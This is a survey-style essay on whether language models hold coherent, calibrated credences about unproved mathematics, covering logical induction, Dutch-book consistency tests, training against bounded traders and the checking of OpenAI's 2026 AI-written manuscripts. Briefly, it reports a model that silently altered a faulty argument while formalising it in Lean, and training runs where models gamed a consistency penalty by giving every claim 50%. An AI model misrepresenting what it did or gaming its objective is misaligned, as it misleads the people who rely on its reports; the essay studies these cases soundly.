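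Language models also do mathematical research. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) tested them on 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. They resolved 147 with a budget of $50 per attempt. With $200 per attempt, the best model resolved 44 of a random sample of 100. Many of these conjectures had probably received little attention, as Adamczewski points out, but until recently a mathematician would have had to settle them. If language models can do this without a theory of logical uncertainty, it's hard to see what the theory was needed for.

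The closest anyone came to making this argument was in a 2017 online discussion of decision theory, before ChatGPT. A commenter compared theories that ignore how much computation is needed to vehicle designs that ignore drag. The commenter wrote that nobody needs Solomonoff induction to build or reason about neural networks, and that logical induction seemed no more promising. Someone working on the theory replied that practical systems would probably come close enough to the logical induction criterion for many of its lessons to apply to them.

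The commenter was right that engineers could build such systems without the theory. Developers did so, and logical induction doesn't appear to have helped them. Garrabrant and colleagues had not promised that it would. They wrote that one should compare their algorithm with Solomonoff's ideal method, not with belief propagation, a fast method that programmers use for approximate inference. But they did hope that the theory would lead to practical methods, and on that point the commenter has been right so far.

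The argument's weakest premise is that models give useful credences to unproved claims. The good calibration results come mainly from problems with known answers. On open problems, the one careful test found useful rankings but very poor probabilities. A defender can reply that the numbers only need rescaling. *DirEAG* (2026) supports this approach for simple maths problems, where it improved calibration by treating stated confidence as evidence to be processed further rather than as a finished probability. But rescaling requires a record of similar problems that have since been settled, and the most interesting conjectures have hardly any such record.

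Language models' success at research isn't evidence that their credences are good. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra solved nine open problems while overestimating its chances about sixfold. A system that can try many approaches with little effort and check the results may do well even with bad credences, because a failed attempt does little harm. That could be a reason to care less about credences in mathematics.

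### Whether models approximate a logical inductor

If the 2017 reply was right, the success of language models would support the theory. On this view, training has produced an approximation to what MIRI described, much as a chess program can approximate Shannon's complete search even if its programmer never read Shannon.

The work on log loss is the best evidence for a connection between logical induction and language models. A logical inductor is calibrated because any lasting error in its credences would let an efficient trader make unlimited money. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a language model is calibrated because correcting any error that was easy to correct would have lowered its loss. In both arguments, the credences are calibrated because no simple strategy can exploit their errors.

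The conditions are very different, though. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, while training removes only errors that the model can easily learn to fix and that matter on the kind of questions it trains on. The argument for language models also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or answers given after long reasoning, and the systems that now do research mathematics rely on both. A logical inductor keeps revising its credences as proofs arrive, but a language model's weights usually stay fixed after training. Any similar revision has to happen while the model reads its prompt.

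Language models can learn from examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3 learned to state its confidence almost as well from 50 examples in its prompt as from training on 10,000. Their result shows that models have this ability, but not which ideal method it resembles, if any.

Some people compare language models to Solomonoff's method. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) claims to prove that a well-trained model's predictions approximate Solomonoff's, but its formula can't be right as it stands, so it does little to support the comparison. The formula implies that after a long text, Solomonoff's probability for the next token is about a quarter of the model's. Over ten more tokens, the two would differ by a factor of about a million, and the gap would keep growing. Solomonoff's method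 can't behave like this, because it always gives a text at least a fixed fraction of the probability that a given program would, however long the text is.

People who know logical induction well disagree about whether language models approximate it. In a more recent online exchange, one researcher guessed that models do something between Solomonoff induction and logical induction when they learn from a prompt, and planned to test this. Another doubted that current models approximate either. They thought a model that has only learned to predict text is more like a collection of small circuits, weighted by how well they fit the data, and that it is hard to say what kind of learning those circuits do. Elsewhere, a researcher reported that models without special training are reasonably good at predicting the kind of sequences Solomonoff's theory covers, but called the evidence very loose.

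Better experiments of this kind could show that models resemble one idealised predictor more than another, but not that a model meets MIRI's criterion, because no finite record of predictions, good or bad, can settle whether a model is a logical inductor. The 2016 paper contains no version of the criterion that specifies how well a reasoner should do by a certain time with a certain amount of computing power, and researchers would need one to test the idea.

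## Tests of whether language models' probabilities are consistent

A handful of questions can show whether a language model's probabilities contradict each other, which is a simpler test than the logical induction criterion. The tester doesn't need to know the right answers, so the test could also work on open conjectures.

A model's probabilities can be well calibrated and still contradict each other. Suppose someone asks a model about many digits of pi, half of them even. The model calculates each digit when asked whether it is even, and answers 0% or 100%, always correctly. It answers 50% without calculating when asked whether the digit is odd. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, the first because they are always correct and the second because half of the digits are odd. But the two probabilities for each digit add up to 50% or 150% rather than 100%. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free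 Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives an abstract version of this example.

A model can also be coherent but badly calibrated, for instance if it gives every digit a 90% chance of being even and a 10% chance of being odd. Calibration is measured by averaging over many claims, whereas a model's probabilities for a single digit can show that it is incoherent.

### A certain profit from three claims

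Suppose a model gives 0.7 to A, 0.6 to B and 0.2 to "A and B". A trader sells one ticket on A and one on B for $1.30 in all, and buys a ticket on "A and B" for $0.20. That leaves $1.10 in hand before the tickets pay out:

| What is true | Trader pays on A and B | Trader collects on "A and B" | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $2.00 | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Only A | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.10 |
| Only B | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.10 |
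| Neither | $0.00 | $0.00 | $1.10 |

This is a Dutch book, since the trader gains at least $0.10 in every case. The probabilities of A and B, 0.7 and 0.6, add up to 1.3, so the probability of "A and B" must be at least 0.3. Comparing the numbers two at a time would not reveal the problem, because "A and B" is less likely than either A or B, as it should be.

To compare models, researchers divide the guaranteed profit by the number of tickets, which gives about $0.033 in this example. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) explain in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that the highest profit per ticket a trader can guarantee also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. Here, lowering the probabilities of A and B by 0.033 each and raising that of "A and B" by 0.033 would make them coherent, and no smaller change would be enough.

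Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed consistency checks for advanced models in 2023. According to Potash's *Latent Coherence* (2026), they aimed to evaluate models on tasks where no one has the right answers. If two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which. In 2024 Paleka and his co-authors used such checks to measure how much a trader could gain by arbitrage against a model's forecasts. They checked selected relations between forecasts and found that more consistent models tended to be more accurate.

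### How large the errors are

For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 models the stock's past 60 daily returns and asked 14 questions about the next day, each in a separate session. The questions covered four ranges of returns and every combination of them. They then looked for the most profitable set of bets across all the answers at once. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to "one or the other", though the first two add up to 0.7833.

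The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could explain at most 0.005 cents. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, the errors grew when questions linked two stocks or several days. They grew even when the number of questions stayed the same, so the increase was partly due to the answers having to satisfy more logical relations.

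Potash tested a different law, which says that the probability of a claim must equal its average probability over the possible explanations of the evidence. In one item, newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and a reader can judge from one paper's record whether it is careful. The right probabilities are 0.258 that the paper is careful, 0.114 that the plant will close if so, and 0.374 that it will close if the paper is careless. The overall probability must therefore be

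0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307.

Seven models estimated each of these numbers in separate sessions, for this kind of item and several others. Potash compared each model's direct answer with the answer implied by its other estimates and measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 on this scale is about 2.5 percentage points. The average gap ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap averaged less than two percentage points.

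Part of each gap was noise from how the questions were worded. Potash asked some questions in three ways and found that four models' inconsistencies, including GPT-6.1 Sol's, persisted across the wordings. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help. The two most consistent models used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came third, used about 16,900. When a model reasoned for longer on one wording of a question than on another, its answers were neither more nor less consistent.

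In a workshop paper, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) report what looks like a more basic failure. They asked Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking factual questions with two steps, such as where the author of *Dracula* was born, and measured its confidence by how many of 16 sampled answers agreed. They also gave the model the answer to the first step and asked only the second. This should be easier, but on 31% of the questions the model was less confident about the second step than about the whole question.

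Some of these cases may be coherent, however. A model that wrongly thinks Mary Shelley wrote *Dracula* could be 90% sure that the book's author was born in London. After learning that Bram Stoker wrote it, the model could be only 60% sure where he was born. This is consistent with the laws of probability, because the first answer depended on a mistake that the model has now corrected. The comparison is a reliable test of coherence only when the model already had the first step right. Some of the 31% may also be noise, since there were only 16 samples per question.

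The rate fell to 4.9% when the same model stated its confidence in words, but its stated confidence was nearly always close to 100%, whether the answer was right or wrong. A model that is certain of everything will pass many consistency checks, because multiplying probabilities of 1 always gives 1, so the lower rate wasn't a sign of better reasoning.

### One claim with several prices

A logical inductor assigns one probability to each sentence on each day, but a language model can give the same claim several probabilities, depending on how someone asks and how they read off the answer.

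Keyi Li, Yihao He and Quanyi Li measured this in *Beyond Calibration*, which shares its title with the paper on models' confidence before and after solving a problem. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. Some of the 160 test items asked whether one sentence follows from another, and the rest were medical research questions with supporting text. Each item had three possible labels. For each label, the models gave one probability that it was right and another that it was not, which made 480 pairs of probabilities.

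Jev's probabilities for a claim and its negation missed adding up to 1 by 0.064 on average. Qwen's missed by 0.293 when the researchers used the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no", but only by 0.122 when the model wrote its probabilities down. Going by its token probabilities, Qwen rejected both the claim and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs, but going by its written probabilities, it more often accepted both. Some of the measured incoherence therefore comes from the method used to extract the probabilities.

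Irrelevant remarks can also make forecasts less consistent. Andrews and Sarkar found this effect in GPT-OSS-120B when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning. Some remarks raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Stating a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and expressing optimism raised it the most. Randomness doesn't explain the model's errors, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. But the inconsistency almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions in one session, so the model could evidently make its answers consistent when it saw them together.

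In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) argues that even a perfect predictor of text would assign different probabilities to the same claim in different contexts. Suppose 80% of formal texts about a claim assert it and 80% of informal ones deny it. A perfect predictor will give the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. If it trades at those probabilities, a trader can buy a bet on the claim for $0.20, sell it back for $0.80 and keep $0.60 whether or not the claim is true.

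More data or a larger model wouldn't close this gap, because the model's predictions of the text are correct. Style is evidence about what a text's author believes, but usually not about whether the claim in a question is true. Log loss rewards the model for using style to infer the author's beliefs, and it includes no comparison of the model's answers to two versions of the same question.

Dragonevskiy also asked four small models the same questions in Russian and in English. A trader who bet on the difference could have guaranteed an average profit of 2 to 15 cents per dollar. The argument predicts this pattern, but Dragonevskiy noticed it only after the planned analysis and doesn't count it as a test.

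### What the errors show about logical uncertainty

None of these studies included questions about unproved mathematics. Andrews and Sarkar used empirical forecasts, which reasoning alone could not settle. Matta and colleagues used factual questions, and the tests of Jev used judgments about short texts.

Potash's study comes closest to mathematics. Some of its items state every number needed to calculate the probability of the plant closing. On the simplest of these, every model was nearly consistent, with an average gap of at most 0.055. But the models mostly solved these items exactly, which left little uncertainty to test. Testing logical uncertainty would require calculations too long for the model to finish, or unsettled conjectures.

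The other studies are still relevant because the claims are logically related even when the claims themselves are empirical. Someone who gives 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 to the three claims about a stock may have good reasons for each number, but has failed to work out what they imply together, and could correct this without observing the stock market.

A logical inductor can make the same mistake, because its prices on any finite number of days can be arbitrary. So the findings alone do not show that language models fall below the standard of logical induction.

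These tests reveal a kind of error that a logical inductor can't keep making forever. If a fast program lists an endless series of claims and their negations, a logical inductor's prices on day n for the nth claim and its negation will add up to about $1.00 once n is large enough. Otherwise a trader could buy or sell both tickets each day and collect the difference. On the 480 pairs in *Beyond Calibration*, this strategy would have made about $31 against Jev and $141 against Qwen's token probabilities, with one ticket on each claim. If a model with fixed weights kept making such errors on new pairs forever, the trader's profit would have no limit.

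The strategy is about as simple as any in the 2016 paper. It compares and adds two prices, which requires no knowledge of the subject. A user could find these errors in a model's mathematical credences in seconds, while others may take a long calculation or a deep theorem to find.

### Training against a trader

If inconsistencies are easy to find, developers could penalise them during training. Dragonevskiy tried this with bounded traders, an idea taken partly from logical induction. The best available trader bets against the model's probabilities, and the model's training loss increases with the trader's guaranteed profit. The trader can bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two question formats.

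Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to stop the project if the median guaranteed profit within a single question format was below 5 cents per dollar. In the first measurements, it was at most 2.4 cents for all four models. But errors were larger on negations and between formats, so Dragonevskiy set new criteria and went ahead with training.

Penalising the profit alone made a model with 1.5 billion parameters much more consistent, but two of the four training runs damaged its ability to tell true from false. Some models learned to give every claim a probability of about 50%, which is consistent because the probabilities of a claim and its negation then add up to about 100%. Others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but didn't match the facts.

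Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for wrong probabilities on claims with known answers. Over ten runs, the typical guaranteed profit from betting on a claim and its negation was 0.15 cents per dollar, compared with 28 cents after ordinary training on the same facts. The profit from betting between formats fell from 11.6 cents to 4.1. Accuracy on new factual questions was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% after ordinary training, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

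Part of the improvement came from the penalty on known answers. Without any trader, the penalty reduced the profit on negations to about 12 cents, but it didn't improve consistency between formats. Training against the trader also made the model more consistent on a kind of three-claim reasoning that it had not trained on.

The results were less reliable for a model with 7 billion parameters. Its errors on negations disappeared, but one of four runs collapsed to about chance accuracy on factual questions, and the method failed the accuracy and stability criteria set in advance. Four further runs with other settings avoided the collapse, but that is too few to show that the problem is solved. Even before this training, the larger model gave extreme probabilities to most claims, so its low scores for inconsistency may partly reflect overconfidence. No independent experts have reviewed the paper,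 and Dragonevskiy kept the criteria in the project's own files instead of an outside registry.

This training objective is much weaker than the logical induction criterion. Its trader holds only two claims at a time and counts only profits that are certain in every possible case. Traders in the 2016 paper can follow any fast strategy, build up wealth over time and profit when proofs arrive. Dragonevskiy limits the objective's trader because small groups of claims are easy to check, while no fast method is known for checking whether a large set of probabilities is fully coherent.

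The comparison also explains why some training runs collapsed. A reasoner who gives 50% to every claim loses nothing to a trader who only exploits cases where the probabilities of a claim and its negation don't add up to 100%. In a logical induction market, such a reasoner would lose to traders who buy theorems, because the deductive process eventually settles those bets. Dragonevskiy's training needed claims with known answers to penalize this behavior in a similar way.

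### Finding miscalibration without an answer key

Kato uses consistency differently, to prove that a model is miscalibrated when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose a model is asked about many items, and always gives 80% to A and 80% to not-A. If A is true of a fraction f of the items, the first answer is off by the distance between 0.8 and f, and the second by the distance between 0.8 and 1 − f. These two errors add up to at least 0.6 for any f:

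- If f is 0.5, both errors are 0.3.
- If f is 0.8, the first error is 0 and the second is 0.6.
- If f is 0.9, the errors are 0.1 and 0.7.

The average calibration error is therefore at least 0.3. Kato calls this kind of lower bound a certificate. More generally, if all of a model's answers are calibrated, their averages must be coherent, even if the answers on individual items are not, so incoherent averages prove that some answers are miscalibrated.

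To apply this to real models, Kato uses a bettor who chooses stakes before seeing each item's probabilities. The stakes can depend on the probability the model will state, but they must change gradually with it, much like traders' orders in the 2016 paper. After each item, the bettor receives the lowest profit that any possible answer would give. If the model is calibrated, the bettor has at most a 1 in 140 chance of multiplying its starting capital by 140. Doing so is therefore strong evidence of miscalibration, and the speed of the bettor's gains gives a lower bound on the error.

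The guarantee holds only if the items are independent random draws from one source, the possible labels cover every case, and whoever runs the test enters the logical relations correctly. A wrong relation could make a good model look bad.

Kato tested Jev and three other systems on sorting news stories and encyclopedia entries by topic, with 2,000 to 10,000 items per test. One of the eight combinations of system and task failed a preliminary check, so Kato didn't test it further. The other seven gave positive certificates, between 0.029 and 0.194, after at most 1,580 items. Each certificate was between about half and nine tenths of the error estimated using the correct labels.

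This method can't detect errors in probabilities that are coherent but wrong, so a certificate of zero doesn't mean a model is calibrated. A positive certificate doesn't identify which answers are wrong. In the example with 80% for both claims, the error could be in the answers about A, the answers about not-A, or both.

Like Garrabrant and colleagues, Kato infers that the probabilities are flawed if a bettor with limited powers profits. Kato's method gives a result after finitely many items, at a stated level of confidence, whereas the 2016 criterion places no limit on how long a reasoner may take to improve. But Kato's method covers only random draws from a fixed source, and it does not require a model to improve as proofs arrive. Because it needs no answer key, it could in principle work on open conjectures drawn at random from a large collection, though Kato tried it only on texts.

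### Whether consistency improves accuracy

There is a mathematical reason to expect some improvement. Moving a set of incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent set, measured by squared distance, reduces the total squared error whatever turns out to be true. This result comes from 2009 work by Joel Predd and colleagues, and Dragonevskiy extends it to sets of probabilities that satisfy only some of the laws of probability.

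For the three claims at the start, the nearest coherent probabilities are about 0.667 for A, 0.567 for B and 0.233 for "A and B":

| What is true | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.890 | 0.887 |
| Only A | 0.490 | 0.487 |
| Only B | 0.690 | 0.687 |
| Neither | 0.890 | 0.820 |

In three of the four cases, the total improves by only about 0.003, and the answer about a single claim can get worse. If only A is true, for example, lowering its probability from 0.7 to 0.667 makes that answer worse.

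Comparisons between models look more encouraging. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, the more consistent of the 15 models also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. This doesn't show that consistency made them accurate, since a more capable model may be better at both.

Inconsistency within a single model is also a useful warning sign. In Potash's study, a model's direct answers had two to five times as much error when they strongly conflicted with its other estimates as when they agreed. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because two conflicting estimates can't both be right. But a user who doesn't know the right answers could use such conflicts to decide which of the model's answers to check.

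Direct attempts to enforce consistency have had mixed results. Dragonevskiy adjusted an untrained small model's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on claims and their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases. The drop doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about squared error and not about how many answers are on the right side of 50%.

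Potash's results suggest one reason why repairs can fail. The answer implied by a model's other estimates was closer to the truth than its direct answer on only 39% to 49% of the items, depending on the model. When the two answers strongly disagreed, the implied answer was closer in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Always using the implied answer in such cases would therefore help Gemini but harm Claude.

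## What learned confidence leaves unaddressed

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by a model it had not released. They claim progress on 372 open problems. OpenAI also supplied versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took roughly as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company warned that some results without a Lean version could contain errors. Mathematicians had to decide how far to trust hundreds of results that nobody outside OpenAI had checked.

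### What happened to the manuscripts

Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) summarised OpenAI's claims. The company said it had fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

By then OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error in one manuscript, which also invalidated a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more, some to repair a proof and one to correct an outdated citation. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release. The true share with mistakes is probably higher, since hardly anyone had had time to read the rest.

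The best-confirmed major result concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter have real part 1/2. The manuscript claims only that none has a real part above 7/8, which would still go far beyond anything known before. This result has a Lean proof, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. Another manuscript claims that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

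Confirmation has been slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 number theory manuscripts, considered seven of them relevant and found only one with a Lean verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). *What the Machine Invented* (2026) surveyed 38 families of results and labelled 19 as having a formalised main result, but did not run the Lean code to check. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported the same three withdrawals and 42% figure.

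### Credence in an unchecked proof

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. A reader who wants to assign a probability first has to decide whether it is for every step of a proof being right or for its conclusion being true, because the two can be very different.

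Eleven OpenAI preprints illustrate this. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, ran an AI checking system called OSVerify on them and found mistakes in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). A reader can turn this record into a credence with Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

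(11 + 1) / (11 + 2) ≈ 92%.

She would then be 92% sure that the next such preprint contains a nontrivial mistake and 92% sure that its main conclusion will survive. But these eleven preprints all claimed progress on central problems, so they may not be typical. The October sign error shows that some mistakes are fatal.

Errors in a release like this are also correlated. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in the argument about equations in fractions and 90% confident in each of the two results it needs. If errors in the three are independent, she should be about 73% confident in the whole proof. If one misunderstanding by the model could have spoiled all three, her confidence might reasonably be higher, because the failures would overlap. It still can't exceed 90%, and she has no obvious way to choose a number between 73% and 90%.

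### What a model's verdict adds

A reader without months to spare could ask another model to check a proof. Nie and colleagues measured how much this helps when valid proofs are rare and wrongly rejecting one is a serious mistake. They allowed a checker to reject at most 5% of the valid proofs and counted how many invalid ones it rejected.

OSVerify separates finding possible errors from judging them. One part repeatedly splits the proof into smaller pieces and looks for errors in the whole text and in each piece. Another part judges each alleged error separately, several times, deciding whether it is real and, if so, whether it invalidates the proof. OSVerify then calculates the share of judgments in which each alleged error was found fatal. The highest share is the proof's score, and OSVerify rejects the proof if the score is above a threshold.

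The table gives results for gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak open model. Nie and colleagues chose weak models in order to imitate problems too hard for the checker to solve reliably.

| Method | Invalid competition proofs rejected | Invalid research-level proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0% | 0% |
| Share of votes among many verdicts | 38% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 58% |
| OSVerify with extra training | 90% | 62% |

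A single verdict gets 0% because it would reject too many valid proofs, and the only way to stay within the 5% limit is to accept every proof.

These figures determine how much a pass should change a reader's mind. Suppose she thinks 10% of a set of research proofs are valid. With plain OSVerify, about 95% of the valid proofs and 42% of the invalid ones pass. Her credence in a proof that passes should be

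0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.42) ≈ 20%.

If she had started at 80%, her confidence after the verdict would be 90%. The verdict is useful, but her confidence afterwards should still depend mostly on what she believed before. The checker helps more by reducing the number of proofs experts have to read. If 10% of proofs are valid, experts would have to read ten on average to find a valid one without any checker, about seven with voting and five with OSVerify.

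Nie and colleagues set the threshold for the 5% limit using proofs whose validity they already knew, and explicitly left calibration aside. In practice, they suggest estimating the threshold from a small sample or from similar problems. For truly new mathematics, this has the same difficulty as rescaling a model's stated confidence, because both need a record of similar cases.

Asking for more verdicts doesn't solve this either. In their experiment, the benefit of extra votes levelled off because the votes share blind spots. For example, twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong with a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem about elliptic curves that had been open for over 55 years. OSVerify then found an error, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If each round had independently had an even chance of catching the error, the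 chance of twelve misses would have been 1 in 4,096. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* presents this as a case study of what OSVerify can do, so the example doesn't show how often OSVerify misses errors.

A specific objection deserves more trust than a general verdict, such as a bare confidence figure of 85%, because a reader can look up the alleged error and judge it herself. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts examined 29 errors that an AI check had flagged in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26. In the other three cases, the AI had compared a correct proof with a more extensive human one and mistaken an omission for a gap.

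Models are less good at telling which errors matter. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, notes that they tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, since either can involve only a couple of symbols. OpenAI's sign error would be easy to dismiss as a typo.

They can also be too suspicious. In an article republished as Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, the mathematician Melissa Lee reports that when she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, it dismissed at least one of the high-profile results as a serious hallucination. She doesn't name the result, so we can't tell whether the model had found a flaw or rejected the claim only because it seemed too good to be true.

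### Formal proof as a way round the problem

Once Lean accepts a proof, a reader can be practically certain of the formal statement, whatever they think of the model that wrote the proof. Like the deductive process in logical induction, the proof settles bets on the statement, but it doesn't determine what probability the statement should have had beforehand.

It also settles only the statement that someone wrote down, which may not match the intended theorem. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that mathematicians translated the main theorems of 50 papers into Lean by hand and reviewed the results. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In seven other cases, the papers had left out assumptions, mostly trivial ones, without which the theorem was false. FormalConjectures, a larger collection with 3,604 statements, had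 accepted 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026. Translating a statement is evidently hard for experts, and models can help check the translation.

This leaves more doubt about some statements than others. The statement of the zeta result takes nine lines of Lean and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so a specialist can quickly see what it claims. But Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed the match for the whole release.

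Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics, is at the other extreme. Proving that the theory exists as a mathematical object is part of one of the Millennium Prize problems, and OpenAI announced such a proof on 26 October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof secret while five physicists examined it. After its release in late November, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argued in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the physicists had mainly checked whether the Lean version agreed with the written claims. He denied that the proof solved half of the prize problem, and objected that a part OpenAI had linked to the Standard Model of particle physics contained no Higgs field. Woit is a fierce critic and considers the announcement a publicity stunt, but his complaint is about what the theorems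 mean, which a proof checker cannot verify.

A valid Lean proof may not show that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. The model silently used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Anyone who took that proof as a check on the original argument would have wrongly concluded that the argument was sound.

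They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. In one step the paper controls certain derivatives of a function using up to four further derivatives of another function, but the Lean code needs five, so it proves a weaker claim. In another step both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A reader can therefore be nearly sure of the theorem but much less sure of a lemma she wants to use from the paper.

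Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can reliably resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose, and that the task is in general harder than deciding whether any given program will stop. This is a worst-case result about all possible texts, so it needn't worry someone who has nine lines to check.

Most open problems have no proof, formal or informal. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős run, the best model solved 2 of 68 open problems. OpenAI's model did better on a different set, but it got at least a partial result on only 372 of the about 4,000 problems it attempted. Formalising known theorems is much easier. By 2 October one system had supplied accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 statements from the *Annals*.

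The Erdős run left 66 problems unsolved, so Lean has no proofs of them to check. Someone deciding which of them to work on, or whether to assume one of them is true, still needs a credence. Formal proof makes good credences less important where proofs are within reach, but it doesn't address the original question elsewhere.

### Claims unlike the training data

A model's record on familiar problems is a much stronger reason to trust it on similar problems than on an open conjecture, and the evidence so far is discouraging. The model that Damani and colleagues trained to output confidence estimates was less well calibrated outside maths, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra solved far fewer of its chosen conjectures than it had predicted.

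Agreement between repeated answers, another common measure of confidence, can also mislead. Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, had three older models answer questions on subjects from school arithmetic to graduate science, 20 times each. To test whether an answer depended on the reasoning, they fed the reasoning back to the model bit by bit. If the model gave its answer before seeing all the steps, the remaining ones evidently weren't needed. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and subject, the more alike the 20 chains of reasoning were, the less the answer depended on them. A model can apparently repeat the same shortcut 20 times, in which case its consistency is little evidence that the shortcut is sound.

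None of these experiments tests credences in open conjectures. The October release would make such a test possible. One could take a model whose training ended before October, cut off its internet access, and ask for its credence in each claim that now has a Lean proof, with some claims replaced by their negations. Its Brier score would measure how accurate those credences were.

The sample would be biased towards problems a model can solve. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems on which its model failed. Publishing them would at least show what the sample leaves out.

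Logical induction doesn't do much better here, since it guarantees nothing about one unfamiliar conjecture on one particular day.

### Predicting one's own later answers

A reasoner who expects to be 90% sure of a claim tomorrow should be about 90% sure today. Logical inductors meet this condition in the long run. One could test a language model for it directly by asking for its current credence in a claim and its prediction of that credence after an hour of reasoning, then letting it reason. Over many claims, the changes in credence should average zero, and the model shouldn't be able to predict the direction of each change.

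Existing experiments come close to testing whether models change their minds in predictable ways, but none does. Kadavath et al. and Khaitan et al. measured only how well models predict their own success. A model could do this perfectly and still change its mind predictably about claims it never settles. *Beyond Calibration* compared models' confidence before and after solving a problem, but didn't ask them to forecast the change.

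The test would be informative because ordinary training does not enforce the condition. Log loss compares each prediction with the text that follows, and a reward for right answers compares the final answer with an answer key, so neither compares what a model believes now with what it will believe after further thought.

### Supposing something impossible

The zeta manuscript provides a new example of a counterpossible. Its proof also rules out Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros, very close to 1, of certain functions related to the zeta function. Number theorists had spent decades working out what would follow if such zeros existed. In 1983, Roger Heath-Brown proved that if there were infinitely many Siegel zeros, there would also be infinitely many twin primes.

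If the new theorem is correct, Heath-Brown's supposition is impossible. In ordinary logic, it then also implies that there are only finitely many twin primes, or that 1 = 2, because an impossible supposition implies every statement. Mathematicians will still regard his answer as the sensible one.

A language model would probably give his answer too, since it is in the literature, but that would be evidence that the model remembers the answer, not that it has a method for such questions. A better test would use a claim that has only just been shown to be impossible and whose consequences nobody has written about. The studies of calibration and consistency included no questions of this kind, so they provide no evidence about how well models handle them.

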